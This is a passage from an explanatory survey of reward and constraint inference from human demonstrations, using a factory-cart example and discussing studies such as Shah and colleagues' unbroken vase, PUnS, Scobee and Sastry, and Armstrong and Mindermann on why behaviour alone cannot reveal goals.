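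In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava about as well when the written objective scored the measurements directly. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the objective scored those labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to learn from behaviour planned on the labels, which made it harder to find rewards that fitted that behaviour when applied to the raw measurements.

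A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. A cart, for example, might avoid a new corridor that would halve its journey. The experiments used objectives that the researchers generated themselves, some at random, so the results show little about the objectives people write. The method allows for random errors by the designer but not for a mistake that most designers share, such as the misleading ranking in Booth and colleagues' study.

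*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this approach by having designers write a separate objective for each of several settings, so they don't have to find one that works everywhere. The program combines these objectives by treating each as evidence about the same underlying goal. The researchers found that this took designers less effort and led to better behaviour.

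### Requirements visible in a room

People often forget to mention a requirement because their surroundings already meet it. Someone who asks a household robot to go to the door may not think of the vase in the middle of the room, because nobody has ever broken it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, realised that the unbroken vase is evidence of what people want. People have been using the room for some time, and it would probably look different if they had wanted something else.

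An unbroken vase is stronger evidence that people care about it the longer they have had the chance to break it. For a rough calculation, suppose there are two equally short ways across the room, and one of them goes through the vase. A person who doesn't care about the vase picks a way at random, so the vase survives five crossings with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 3 per cent. Suppose also that a person who does care always walks around it. If the prior probability that the person cares is 10 per cent, finding the vase intact raises it to 78 per cent after five crossings, but only to 18 per cent after one.

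Shah and colleagues' program does this for every possible history. It sees only the present state of the room, *s*₀, so for each candidate reward function it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

*P*(*s*₀ | reward) = Σ *P*(past ending in *s*₀ | reward)

The method assumes that the person made noisy choices throughout and searches for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot then adds this reward to the one in its instructions.

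They compared the program with three others in small simulated rooms. One followed its instructions literally and broke the vase. Another avoided any change to the room, which saved the vase. But when the room also had a toy train running around a track, it broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The third avoided closing off future possibilities, so it protected both the vase and the train.

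Only Shah and colleagues' program could also infer changes that people want. In one room, a person had used one of two batteries to keep the train running, and the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. The robot put the remaining battery in the train and then went to the door, while the other robots let the train stop. In another room, the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket near some trees, so it picked more apples. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether this is desirable, since a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

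The program can fail when people never had a chance to do the damage. In one room, the vase was far from any route the person would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot broke it. Surprisingly, the robot did better when it did not know where the person had started, because it then had to consider starting points from which the person would have passed the vase.

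These were proofs of concept in rooms so small that the program could list every state. The program also had an exact model of how each room worked, and the researchers chose its features by hand. Without a model of how things work, a robot cannot distinguish what people have arranged from what would have happened anyway.

The idea may still be useful in a factory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet next to a paved path, which suggests that people have chosen to keep off the carpet. Similarly, a fire door that is always shut beside a busy corridor suggests that somebody keeps closing it. A cart could learn from this that the door should stay shut, which it could not learn from any number of trips along B.

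### Reward inference with language models and robots

The older methods typically need an engineer to choose the features, or a great many demonstrations if the program learns from raw measurements. Work in 2025 and 2026 uses language models to reduce both requirements.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The robot described the scene with 19 numbers. Given a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marked which numbers mattered. During training, the program randomly changed the other numbers and penalised the reward function if its score changed. The method still used the exponential formula of Ziebart and colleagues to fit the demonstrations. An earlier method that also used instructions needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations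 to do as well.

When the instruction was only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations by moving a real robot arm by hand. The gap between the best available path and the one selected by the learned reward function was 44.8 per cent smaller than with the earlier method.

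However, the approach could backfire when an instruction is incomplete. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also hold the mug upright without thinking about it. If the language model marks the mug's angle as irrelevant, training will teach the reward function to ignore a requirement that appeared only in the demonstration. The simulated tests did not cover this case because the instructions were based on the same features as the simulated person's preferences.

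*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as computer code. It scores each version of the code by how well that version separates situations in expert recordings from other situations. It keeps the best versions and shows the language model the cases they got wrong, so that the model can correct the code. People can read the resulting code, which is an advantage over a neural network. A cart driver who sees a line that subtracts 5 for passing the fire door can object that the real reason is the signature.

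On a set of simulated maze tasks, the method used 8 expert recordings per task. A learner trained on its reward code for all the tasks together succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent using the true reward. An older neural-network method succeeded 31 per cent of the time with 2,000 recordings per task. The comparison somewhat favours the reward code because it had direct access to each object's type and colour, while the neural network worked from images.

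Even code that separates the recordings perfectly may be a poor reward to learn from. On a task that involved opening a matching door, the learner succeeded 35 per cent of the time with the inferred reward and 79 per cent with the true one. The method also struggles when a situation takes very many numbers to describe, as with a simulated human body.

Other researchers infer rewards to train language models themselves. Developers often train a model to predict an expert's written answer one piece at a time. This is behavioural cloning, and it can fail in the same way once the model strays from what the expert wrote. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative that learns a reward function and a policy together. The reward function is trained to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, while the model is trained to write answers that the reward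 function cannot distinguish from the expert's.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a similar method to experts' written reasoning about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Training with the inferred reward worked better than copying the experts' reasoning in most of the settings tested. Using the reward to choose among a model's answers raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the reward could locate errors in reasoning with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. Because these questions have known answers, the results are easy to check but provide limited evidence about requirements nobody has stated.

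Copying behaviour and inferring the goal behind it may be closely related. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, training a language model to copy expert text is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The probabilities the model learns contain a reward for each piece of text, which the researchers extracted and used to train the model further. Developers may therefore be able to get more out of the demonstrations they already have.

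Most of these methods produce a single reward function and don't show how many others would have fitted the behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to language models and infers a probability distribution over rewards. It then checks how far that distribution can be trusted and whether the inferred reward is useful for training. For the cart, this approach would give a range of plausible door penalties, mostly above 2 minutes, whereas Ng and Russell's method gives only the number 5.

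## Inferring rules and constraints from behaviour

The earlier calculation sent the cart past the fire door when route B was blocked, because the cart will take a penalized route whenever the alternative scores worse. But if the fire inspector has forbidden carts on route A, the requirement is a rule, and the cart should not take that route however much time it would save.

### Requirements that a score represents badly

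*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot has to reach a yellow tile to recharge, without touching any red tiles, which are lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

The drying requirement depends on the robot's history. A reward function that scores only the tile under the robot gives a yellow tile the same score whether the robot arrives wet or dry. An engineer could add "is wet" to the description of each situation, but only after finding out that wetness matters. Recording the robot's whole history would cover any such rule, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trip. The same problem arises with the cart if somebody must sign for the parts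 before they reach the assembly line.

Scores are also hard to combine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn one reward function for a robot to recharge without touching lava and another for it to dry off. When they averaged the two, the robot stopped avoiding lava. When they took the lower of the two scores, a wet robot had no incentive to dry off or recharge. Multiplying them almost worked but had similar faults. Rules are easier to combine, because a trip meets "X and Y" exactly when it meets X and meets Y.

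Finally, a robot can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward. One learned reward function kept the robot off the lava, but when the researchers removed a recharging tile, the highest-scoring path went through lava. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.69, so a reward four steps away counted for 23 per cent of its full value and one ten steps away for about 2 per cent. The benefit of reaching a reward sooner can therefore easily outweigh the penalty for crossing lava.

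Some goals are a matter of degree, such as running as fast as possible. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest replacing them with true-or-false goals, such as winning the race. This works if every extra moment on the track brings some risk of losing. But if the only requirement is that faster is better, as with some deliveries, the goal still needs a numerical score.

### How demonstrations support a rule

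In their method, a rule is a set of trajectories, where a trajectory is the complete record of a trip over a fixed number of steps. A trip either belongs to the set or doesn't. Let *p* be the share of demonstrations that meet the rule, and *q* the share of trips that would meet it if the robot moved at random. The principle of maximum entropy then gives the probability of each demonstration as its probability under random movement, multiplied by

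*p* / *q* if it meets the rule, or (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*) if it breaks the rule

If all five demonstrations meet a rule, *p* is 1 and each demonstration multiplies the rule's support by 1/*q*. Together they multiply it by 2⁵ = 32 if random movement would meet the rule half the time, but by only 1.05 if random movement would meet it 99 per cent of the time. Demonstrations are therefore strong evidence for a rule only if the rule is hard to meet by accident. Because *p* can be below 1, the method allows for demonstrators who sometimes fail.

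In the experiment, the robot already had the rule about recharging and lava, and had to infer the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules from the four colours, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". Calculating *q* was the slow part, taking 0.4 seconds per rule on average.

The search saves time by using the fact that some rules imply others. If rule X implies rule Y, random movement meets X no more often than Y. When the same demonstrations meet both, X therefore has at least as much support, and the program can skip the calculation for Y. It starts with the strictest rules and works towards looser ones, calculating *q* only when a rule fits more demonstrations than the stricter rules directly before it. It needed 172 calculations and about 95 seconds to find the right rule:

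whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown

The robot could then join this rule to the old one with "and". The result shows the method can work, but it comes from a single small grid, and the researchers had already told the program which colours existed.

### Several possible rules at once

The search returns only the most probable rule, which may be only slightly more probable than the next. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, instead estimate a probability for each of many rules. (They are not the Shah and colleagues who studied the unbroken vase.) They write each rule as a temporal-logic formula with three parts: things that must always hold, things that must happen eventually, and things that must happen in a certain order. For a person setting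 a dinner table, one such formula is

□ ¬ *touching the centrepiece* ∧ ◇ *bowl in place* ∧ (¬ *bowl in place* U *plate in place*)

The new symbol, U, means "until", so the last part requires the bowl to stay off the table until the plate is there.

The program starts by giving each possible formula a prior probability, which depends partly on the kinds of ordering the researchers allow. One version allows separate chains, such as plate, then small plate, then bowl, with everything else in any order. Another also allows branching orders. The program then updates these probabilities using the demonstrations. Each of a formula's *n* parts can be true or false, giving 2ⁿ combinations, so the chance of meeting them all by luck halves with each added part. The support a formula gains from a demonstration that meets it therefore doubles with each added part. The researchers set the penalty for a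 violation so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels four that meet it.

Researchers recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight pieces, using motion capture to track the pieces and the people's wrists. When the plate, small plate and bowl belonged in a stack, people had to put them down in that order. The program that inferred the rules found the correct formula every time if the required orders formed separate chains. When the orders branched, it added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon, even after all 71 demonstrations. Nobody had required this, but people had done it in all but four cases. A method can therefore mistake a habit that most operators share for a rule. But a method that gave up a rule after a single violation would lose real rules whenever an operator made a mistake.

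The method learns only from acceptable demonstrations, which are usually easier to obtain than unacceptable ones. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) later extended it to learn from both.

### Acting when the rule is uncertain

A robot with several possible rules has to decide which ones to follow. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare four ways of deciding:

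1. Follow only the most likely formula.
2. Meet as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
3. Add the probabilities of the formulas a trip meets and subtract those of the formulas it breaks, then choose the trip with the highest total. They call this minimum regret.
4. Ignore the least likely formulas, up to a chosen total probability, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

Suppose the probability is 0.7 that the bowl only has to be on the table and 0.3 that the plate must also go down before it. Under minimum regret, putting the bowl down first scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while putting the plate down first scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The robot therefore starts with the plate, even though the order probably doesn't matter, because doing so satisfies both possible rules.

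The choice between these methods matters more when formulas conflict. In one of their examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and both conflict with a third that has a probability of 0.8. A robot that satisfies as many formulas as possible will satisfy the first two and violate the third, which is probably right. This makes sense if each formula comes from a different expert whose wishes deserve equal weight, but not if all three are guesses about the same requirement.

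The table-setting test used the probabilities that the earlier method had assigned to 25 possible formulas based on 30 demonstrations. The correct formula was only the fourth most likely. For each method tested, the robot arm set the table 20 times, and a simulation ran 20,000 more trials.

| Method | Formulas considered | Violations in 20 robot trials | Violations in 20,000 simulated trials | Different orders in simulation |
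|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Ignore the least likely 10% | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Ignore the least likely 30% | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely formula only | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so a robot that followed it broke that rule about half the time. Considering just three formulas prevented nearly all these errors. More cautious robots varied their orders less. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders for the eight pieces. This loss of variety hardly matters for setting a dinner table, but it could matter if a robot needed an unusual order to get around an obstacle.

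The correct formula was among the 25, so the test does not show what happens when it is missing. Minimum regret also brings back trade-offs between rules. Because it weighs each rule by its probability, the robot will break one rule to satisfy others with a higher total probability, even if breaking that rule would do far more harm than breaking the others.

### What a time-saving operator avoids

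The rule-finding methods above compare the operator's behaviour with random choice and can go wrong when the operator has an obvious objective. A cart choosing at random among its three routes would meet the rule "take B" a third of the time and "never take A" two-thirds of the time. Three trips along B therefore multiply the support for "take B" by 27, but for "never take A" by only 3.4, under Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' formula. A cart that adopted "take B" would be stuck as soon as a delivery blocked B.

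Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known objective, such as saving time, and look for what the operator conspicuously avoids. They use the noisy-choice model to predict what an operator with no constraints would do. A ban removes some of the predicted trips and shares their probability among the rest, so the ban that best explains the demonstrations is the one that

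removes the most predicted probability without removing any demonstration

When time is the only consideration, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to A, 0.12 to B and 0.01 to C. Banning A removes 0.88 of the probability and raises B's to 0.95. Banning C removes almost nothing and leaves B's at 0.12. A ban on B is impossible because the drivers use it.

This reasoning, taken to its limit, would lead to a ban on everything that no operator did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one ban at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. If drivers always take B, the measure of misfit is −ln *P*(B), which starts at 2.13 and falls to 0.05 after A is banned. Banning C as well could remove only the remaining 0.05, less than the minimum improvement of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry required in their experiments, so the search stops with only A banned.

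In one experiment, researchers first recorded people walking across an empty floor to learn how they normally walked. They then put an obstacle in the middle and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. From the change in paths, the program inferred that the obstacle was there, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle as forbidden.

The method works only if every demonstration obeys the ban. If one driver used door A once in an emergency, the method could no longer infer a ban on A, however many other trips avoided it. And if the drivers use B only out of habit, the method still infers a ban on A.

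*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, where an operator may accept some risk of breaking a limit. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on Scobee and Sastry's work, but it trains a classifier to tell the operator's trips from the program's own instead of testing bans one by one.

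*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a similar loop. The program first finds the policy that earns the most reward under its current guess at the constraint. It then changes the guess to separate the situations this policy reaches from those the expert reaches, and repeats. For the cart, the first policy would take A, which no driver does, so the program would mark A as forbidden. The next policy would take B, so there would be nothing left to separate.

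### A ban or a high price

The drivers may avoid route A because it is banned or because they count passing the fire door as a 5-minute penalty, and their trips barely distinguish the two. The probability that a driver takes B is 0.95 under the ban and 0.91 under the penalty. Each trip along B therefore favours the ban by a factor of only 1.05, and it would take about 50 trips to reach odds of ten to one. With a 10-minute penalty, it would take about 7,200.

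The explanations predict different behaviour when a delivery blocks B. With the 5-minute penalty, A and C both count as 9 minutes, so a driver is equally likely to take either, whereas the ban forces the driver to take C. One trip along C while B is blocked therefore doubles the odds of the ban, which is about as much evidence as 15 ordinary trips along B provide. One trip along A would rule out the ban.

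| | Probability of each route with B open | Probability of each route with B blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the door costs 5 minutes | A 0.05, B 0.91, C 0.05 | A 0.5, C 0.5 |
| Route A is banned | B 0.95, C 0.05 | C 1 |

Even when a corridor is blocked, it is hard to tell a ban from a 10-minute penalty, because the penalty makes A count as 14 minutes and a driver will almost certainly take C either way. The distinction matters when every permitted route is very slow. Suppose C is also closed for repairs and the only other route takes an hour. A cart with a 10-minute penalty will pass the fire door, while a cart with a ban will take the hour-long route.

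Mistaking a ban for a preference that other goals can outweigh can lead to a serious violation under unusual pressure. The opposite mistake wastes time, and in an emergency it can also do harm. A ban is therefore the safer guess where a violation would be hard to undo and somebody can authorise exceptions.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Since one trip with B blocked is so informative, an engineer could close B for an afternoon and watch the drivers. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice for robots that move around obstacles the learner cannot see. Their program works as follows:

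1. Find the places where the existing demonstrations pressed against a limit. A path that would otherwise be as short as possible bends only where something forces it to.
2. Fit a statistical model of the limit to these places. The model gives a best guess for every point and a measure of how uncertain it is.
3. Draw several plausible versions of the limit from the model, and on each one find the most uncertain point of the boundary.
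4. Choose a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path should press against the boundary near that point.
5. Obtain demonstrations between the chosen points and repeat.

They compared this with choosing the start and goal at random. On three obstacle shapes with a simulated wheeled robot, the program correctly classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 per cent of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 per cent for random choice. With a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19 per cent and 94.23 per cent. Most of the extra errors from random choice were near the edges of obstacles, where accuracy matters most.

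An optimiser produced the demonstrations in the simulations, so the simulated operators always took a path that no small change could improve. If a human driver wanders a little, the program could wrongly infer an obstacle from a bend in the path. Operators may also refuse some requests, because the program chooses starting points that are only probably safe.

### Learning limits without unsafe data

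A program that learns a constraint often needs examples of behaviour that breaks it. Some methods let the program explore, so it may break the constraint while learning. Others use recordings of careless behaviour, which may be dangerous to collect. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) calculate the bad examples instead.

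Their program first learns from expert recordings how the system moves. It then takes a short stretch of a recording, changes the expert's actions slightly, and predicts what would have followed. If the altered actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, the program labels the altered version as probably forbidden. Both reward totals include an estimate of the reward available after the stretch, so a short-term gain that leads to a dead end does not count.

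The justification is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert's path is the best permitted one, and an altered path has a higher reward without breaking any limit. Following the altered path and then continuing in the best permitted way would give a permitted path better than the expert's, which contradicts the first assumption. The altered path must therefore break a limit. The proof assumes a perfect expert and perfect predictions, which real systems only approximate, so the program treats the labels as uncertain evidence.

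The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured accuracy by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true forbidden regions by the total area the two covered. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. The new method did better with less data, since ICSDICE also had recordings that could include violations. When the researchers planned routes with the learned maps, the share of time spent in forbidden areas fell from 14–21 per cent to 4–9 per cent. Some of the remaining violations came from the controller, which cut corners even when it had the true map.

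On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method's constraints reduced average violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. On one task, violations fell from 82 to 15 in every 1,000 steps, and the robot also earned slightly more reward, but on three of the tasks the safer robot earned less. The method also has to be given the reward, so it can wrongly infer a constraint from a preference that the reward leaves out.

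### How far learned policies are from human safety

The demonstrations in both earlier studies came mainly from programs. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) instead recorded people controlling simulated robots from a keyboard, with 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, estimates how likely each situation is to appear in the demonstrations and keeps the program being trained from assigning a higher expected reward to an unfamiliar situation than to a similar demonstrated one. SafeQIL doesn't produce an explicit list of constraints, and it still learns partly by trying actions in the simulator.

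They compared it with several alternatives, including VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints, and an ordinary learner that ignored safety. A higher safety cost means more or worse violations.

| Task | Safety cost, ordinary learner | Safety cost, VICRL | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
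| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press the right button | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box to a goal | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The people had a safety cost of zero on all four tasks, and none of the learned policies achieved this on any task. On the first task, VICRL was less safe than the learner that ignored safety. It was the safest on the other three, but on the button and box tasks it was so cautious that its reward fell to −14.1 and −9.1. SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on all four tasks but largely failed to complete the button and box tasks.

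Boundaries were the easiest limits to learn, probably because a person who circles near a boundary repeatedly shows where it is. A learner moving among many objects has more ways to reach situations that no demonstration covered. The averages come from three training runs per method and some vary widely, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Limits that leave no trace

All these methods can infer a constraint only if it changed what the operator did. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the robot had to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one of the hidden constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The program never found this ban, because a robot heading right would hardly ever make such a move. Qiu and colleagues' program also learns only from places where a path reaches a limit, and Zhang and colleagues' program looks for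 forbidden areas only where breaking the limit would have earned more reward.

The drivers' trips give little evidence about whether carts may use route C, because the drivers have little reason to take a 9-minute route while B is open. Three trips along B favour a ban on both A and C over a ban on A alone by only 1.16 to 1. If a delivery blocks B, a cart that has correctly learned to avoid A will take C, and it will break a second rule if C crosses a yard where carts are forbidden.

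A more capable system meets more of these limits because it has options that the operators never had. If a factory's old carts could not go faster than walking pace, no recording shows a driver slowing down to obey a speed limit. A new cart that can go three times as fast could be trained on every recorded trip without learning that limit.

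## Checking what behaviour leaves undecided

Several explanations fit the drivers' trips along route B. The drivers may want to keep away from the fire door on route A, dislike a noisy machine there, or wrongly believe that A takes 7 minutes. Or a trainer may have told them in their first week to take B, and they have done so ever since. Under each explanation, the drivers would take B on every ordinary trip, so recording more of these trips would not help an engineer choose between the explanations.

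Suppose builders now move the fire door to another part of the factory, and the drivers know about it.

| Why the drivers avoid A | Drivers' route after the move | Best route for a driverless cart before the move | Best route for a driverless cart after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire door | A | B | A |
| The noise | B | A | A |
| A wrong belief about the time | B | A | A |
| The trainer's instruction | B | Depends on the trainer's reason | Depends on the trainer's reason |

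Noise that only bothers drivers doesn't matter for a driverless cart, and the cart's route need not repeat the drivers' mistake about the time. An engineer could therefore predict the drivers' route perfectly and still choose the wrong one for the cart.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

Unlimited observation would not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy *π*:

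*p*(*R*) = *π*

Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that policy *π*, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces *π*.

Some of the alternatives are alarming. With a 5-minute penalty for the fire door, routes A, B and C score −9, −6 and −9, so a driver who always picks the highest score takes B. If the signs are reversed, the scores are 9, 6 and 9, and a driver who always picks the lowest score also takes B. The trips therefore can't show whether the driver is a perfect maximiser of *R* or a perfect minimiser of −*R*. But a cart that adopted the reversed scores and maximised them would take A or C instead.

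When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

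The simplest pairs are also absurd. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. A pair in which the drivers want nothing and follow the policy mechanically is almost that short. A sensible pair also has to describe people's biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

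The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The result about *R* and −*R* does not depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. An engineer can build in similar assumptions. The noisy-choice model, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out drivers who always pick the worst route.

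Economists make a similar assumption when they infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in both economics and machine learning, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The inferred preferences can still be useful. Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But this case is favourable because travellers can usually find out how long each route takes. Assuming that people choose well is riskier when they may be misinformed, like cart drivers who have never timed route A.

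Another reply is that observers can use more than one kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat it, but he is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has those cards. Her decision fits both goals, but watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish them, as would knowing how she reached the decision.

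What Alice says about her goals is also behaviour that needs interpretation, so asking her helps only if people usually mean what they say. That assumption is much easier to accept than assuming that people always choose the best option.

Finally, some differences between reward functions never matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, set out the changes that leave every policy in the same order of preference:

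1. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
2. Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.
3. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving, with an allowance for the delay.

An engineer doesn't need to resolve any of these. But the sign of *R* matters, because swapping *R* for −*R* reverses the order of preference. The size of the door penalty also matters, because it determines whether the cart takes A or C when B is blocked.

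### Wrong models of the person

Assumptions about people make it possible to infer their goals, but wrong assumptions lead to wrong inferences. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that the person wanted a walk. The same program may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

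People also put things off. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious but worthwhile task and does it on the last possible day. A standard program assumed that she chose well apart from random errors. After six days of delay, it rated it very likely that she did not care about the task. When she finally did the task, the program treated the whole sequence as random and returned to roughly its original estimate. Another version, which allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, never rated it likely that she didn't care.

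Short records can also hide how individuals change. Websites often record many people briefly but rarely follow one person for long. If polls of different people show support for a candidate rising by 2 points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Even a long record of one person may leave out the purpose of what they do. It can show a student reading course notes online every day but not the exam or the job that followed.

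Long plans can make a wrong explanation look more accurate than the right one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program based on the assumption that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A program that models the plan but gets a few details wrong may do worse. But if a shortcut becomes available, only the program that models the plan will predict that the person takes it.

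An engineer who chooses the model that best predicts the drivers' behaviour may choose the wrong one. A model can gain accuracy by predicting details unrelated to the goal, such as how sharply drivers turn.

### Doing a task and teaching it

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally short, a person who only wants to get somewhere crosses the grass half the time, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always crosses it to show that it is allowed.

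Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. The probability falls to one third if the robot assumes ordinary behaviour, and to zero if it assumes teaching, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was not teaching, assuming that they were makes the robot certain that the grass is forbidden without good evidence. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as an ordinary walker, only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

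Milli and Dragan proved that this pattern holds in general. Let *U* be how well the person and the robot do together, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption second:

*U*(teaching, teaching) ≥ *U*(teaching, ordinary) ≥ *U*(ordinary, ordinary) ≥ *U*(ordinary, teaching)

The two outer steps hold because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct. The middle step holds because teaching is meant to help a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour. A robot that wrongly assumes ordinary behaviour therefore never does worse than one that wrongly assumes teaching.

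They then used demonstrations from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants were only trying to score well, while others knew that a learner would see their route. Inferences were more accurate under the assumption of ordinary behaviour, even for people who were trying to teach, although in that case the difference could be due to chance. Part of the reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70 per cent of these people better than the ordinary one did. Simulations suggested that this could lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which was not enough to explain the whole result.

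For the cart, it is safer to interpret the drivers' trips as ordinary work, even if some drivers were told they were training a machine.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate found that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward function. One source of error is the discount factor *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less.

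For example, suppose a person is indifferent to entering a certain corridor, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to them by 0.90. A program wrongly assumes 0.91. It could infer a reward function that gives 910 points for entering the corridor and takes away 1,000 on the next step. At 0.91, the loss counts as 910, so the two cancel, which fits the person's indifference. At the true value of 0.90, the loss counts as only 900, so the corridor is worth 10 points. If the function instead gave 910,000 points and took away a million, the corridor would be worth 10,000.

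Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one. The worst case may never occur, because a program set to favour small rewards would not return 910 and −1,000 when zero fits equally well. But favouring small rewards is another assumption, and it must not rule out the person's true reward function.

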